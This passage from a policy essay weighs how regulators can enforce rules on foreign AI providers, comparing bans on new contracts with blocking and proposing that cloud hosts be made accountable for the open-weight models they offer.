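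A ban on new contracts, modelled on Turkey's advertising ban, would be gentler than a block. Suppose a provider has 100,000 subscribers in the country paying €20 a month, and gains 5,000 more each month. A block would cost it €2 million a month and cut off all its subscribers. A ban on new contracts would cost it €100,000 in the first month and €200,000 in the second. If no existing subscriber left, the total after six months would be €2.1 million, and nobody would have lost the service. The regulator could enforce the ban through app stores, payment companies and business customers, all of which have a presence in the country. It could cancel most of the fine once the provider appoints a representative, as Turkey did, and reserve blocking for a provider that still refuses and whose service poses a serious risk.

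Blocking services and threatening local staff work only on a provider that wants to stay in the market. Rumble did not value the Brazilian market enough to comply. A regulator should therefore expect a small AI company with few local users to leave, and decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

A government that blocks American services should also expect the US government to react. The US Treasury sanctioned Moraes in July 2025 and lifted the sanctions that December.

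### Models that anyone can download

Blocking does much less when the developer has published the model's weights. DeepSeek's R1 was already on thousands of computers when Italy blocked the company's chatbot. That same week, Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their own cloud platforms, where customers send their prompts to Microsoft or Amazon, not to DeepSeek. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, both Chinese, and many models from the French company Mistral are available in the same way.

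DeepSeek sells access to its models, and a regulator can threaten that income. But the company could end its paid service in the country and keep publishing weights that people there download.

The regulator then has to turn to whoever is running the model.

| Who has the model | What a regulator can require | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company that hosts it | Stop offering it, add filters, report incidents | How the developer trained it |
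| A business that built a product on it | Test, fix or withdraw the product | Faults that only the developer could trace |
| A website that distributes the weights | Remove the files for local visitors | Copies already downloaded |
| A person with a copy at home | Very little in practice | Nearly everything |

Streck's question about Starlink has a better answer for a cloud company that hosts an AI model. Starlink could not have made X obey, but the cloud company chose to host the model and can stop. Holding the company responsible for its own service is fair, but punishing it because the developer has no representative would be harder to defend, especially where the law exempts open-source developers from naming one, as the EU AI Act does.

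A more practical rule would make the host responsible for the version of the model it offers. The host would keep a record of which model it runs and what it has changed, hold the developer's published documentation and its own test results, and be able to withdraw the model within a few days if the regulator finds a serious fault. Large cloud companies have offices, money and engineers in most countries where they sell, so a regulator could serve legal papers on them, question them and fine them without any new kind of representative. However, they could not explain why the developer's training produced the fault, and a business that runs the model on its own servers would need to keep similar records itself.
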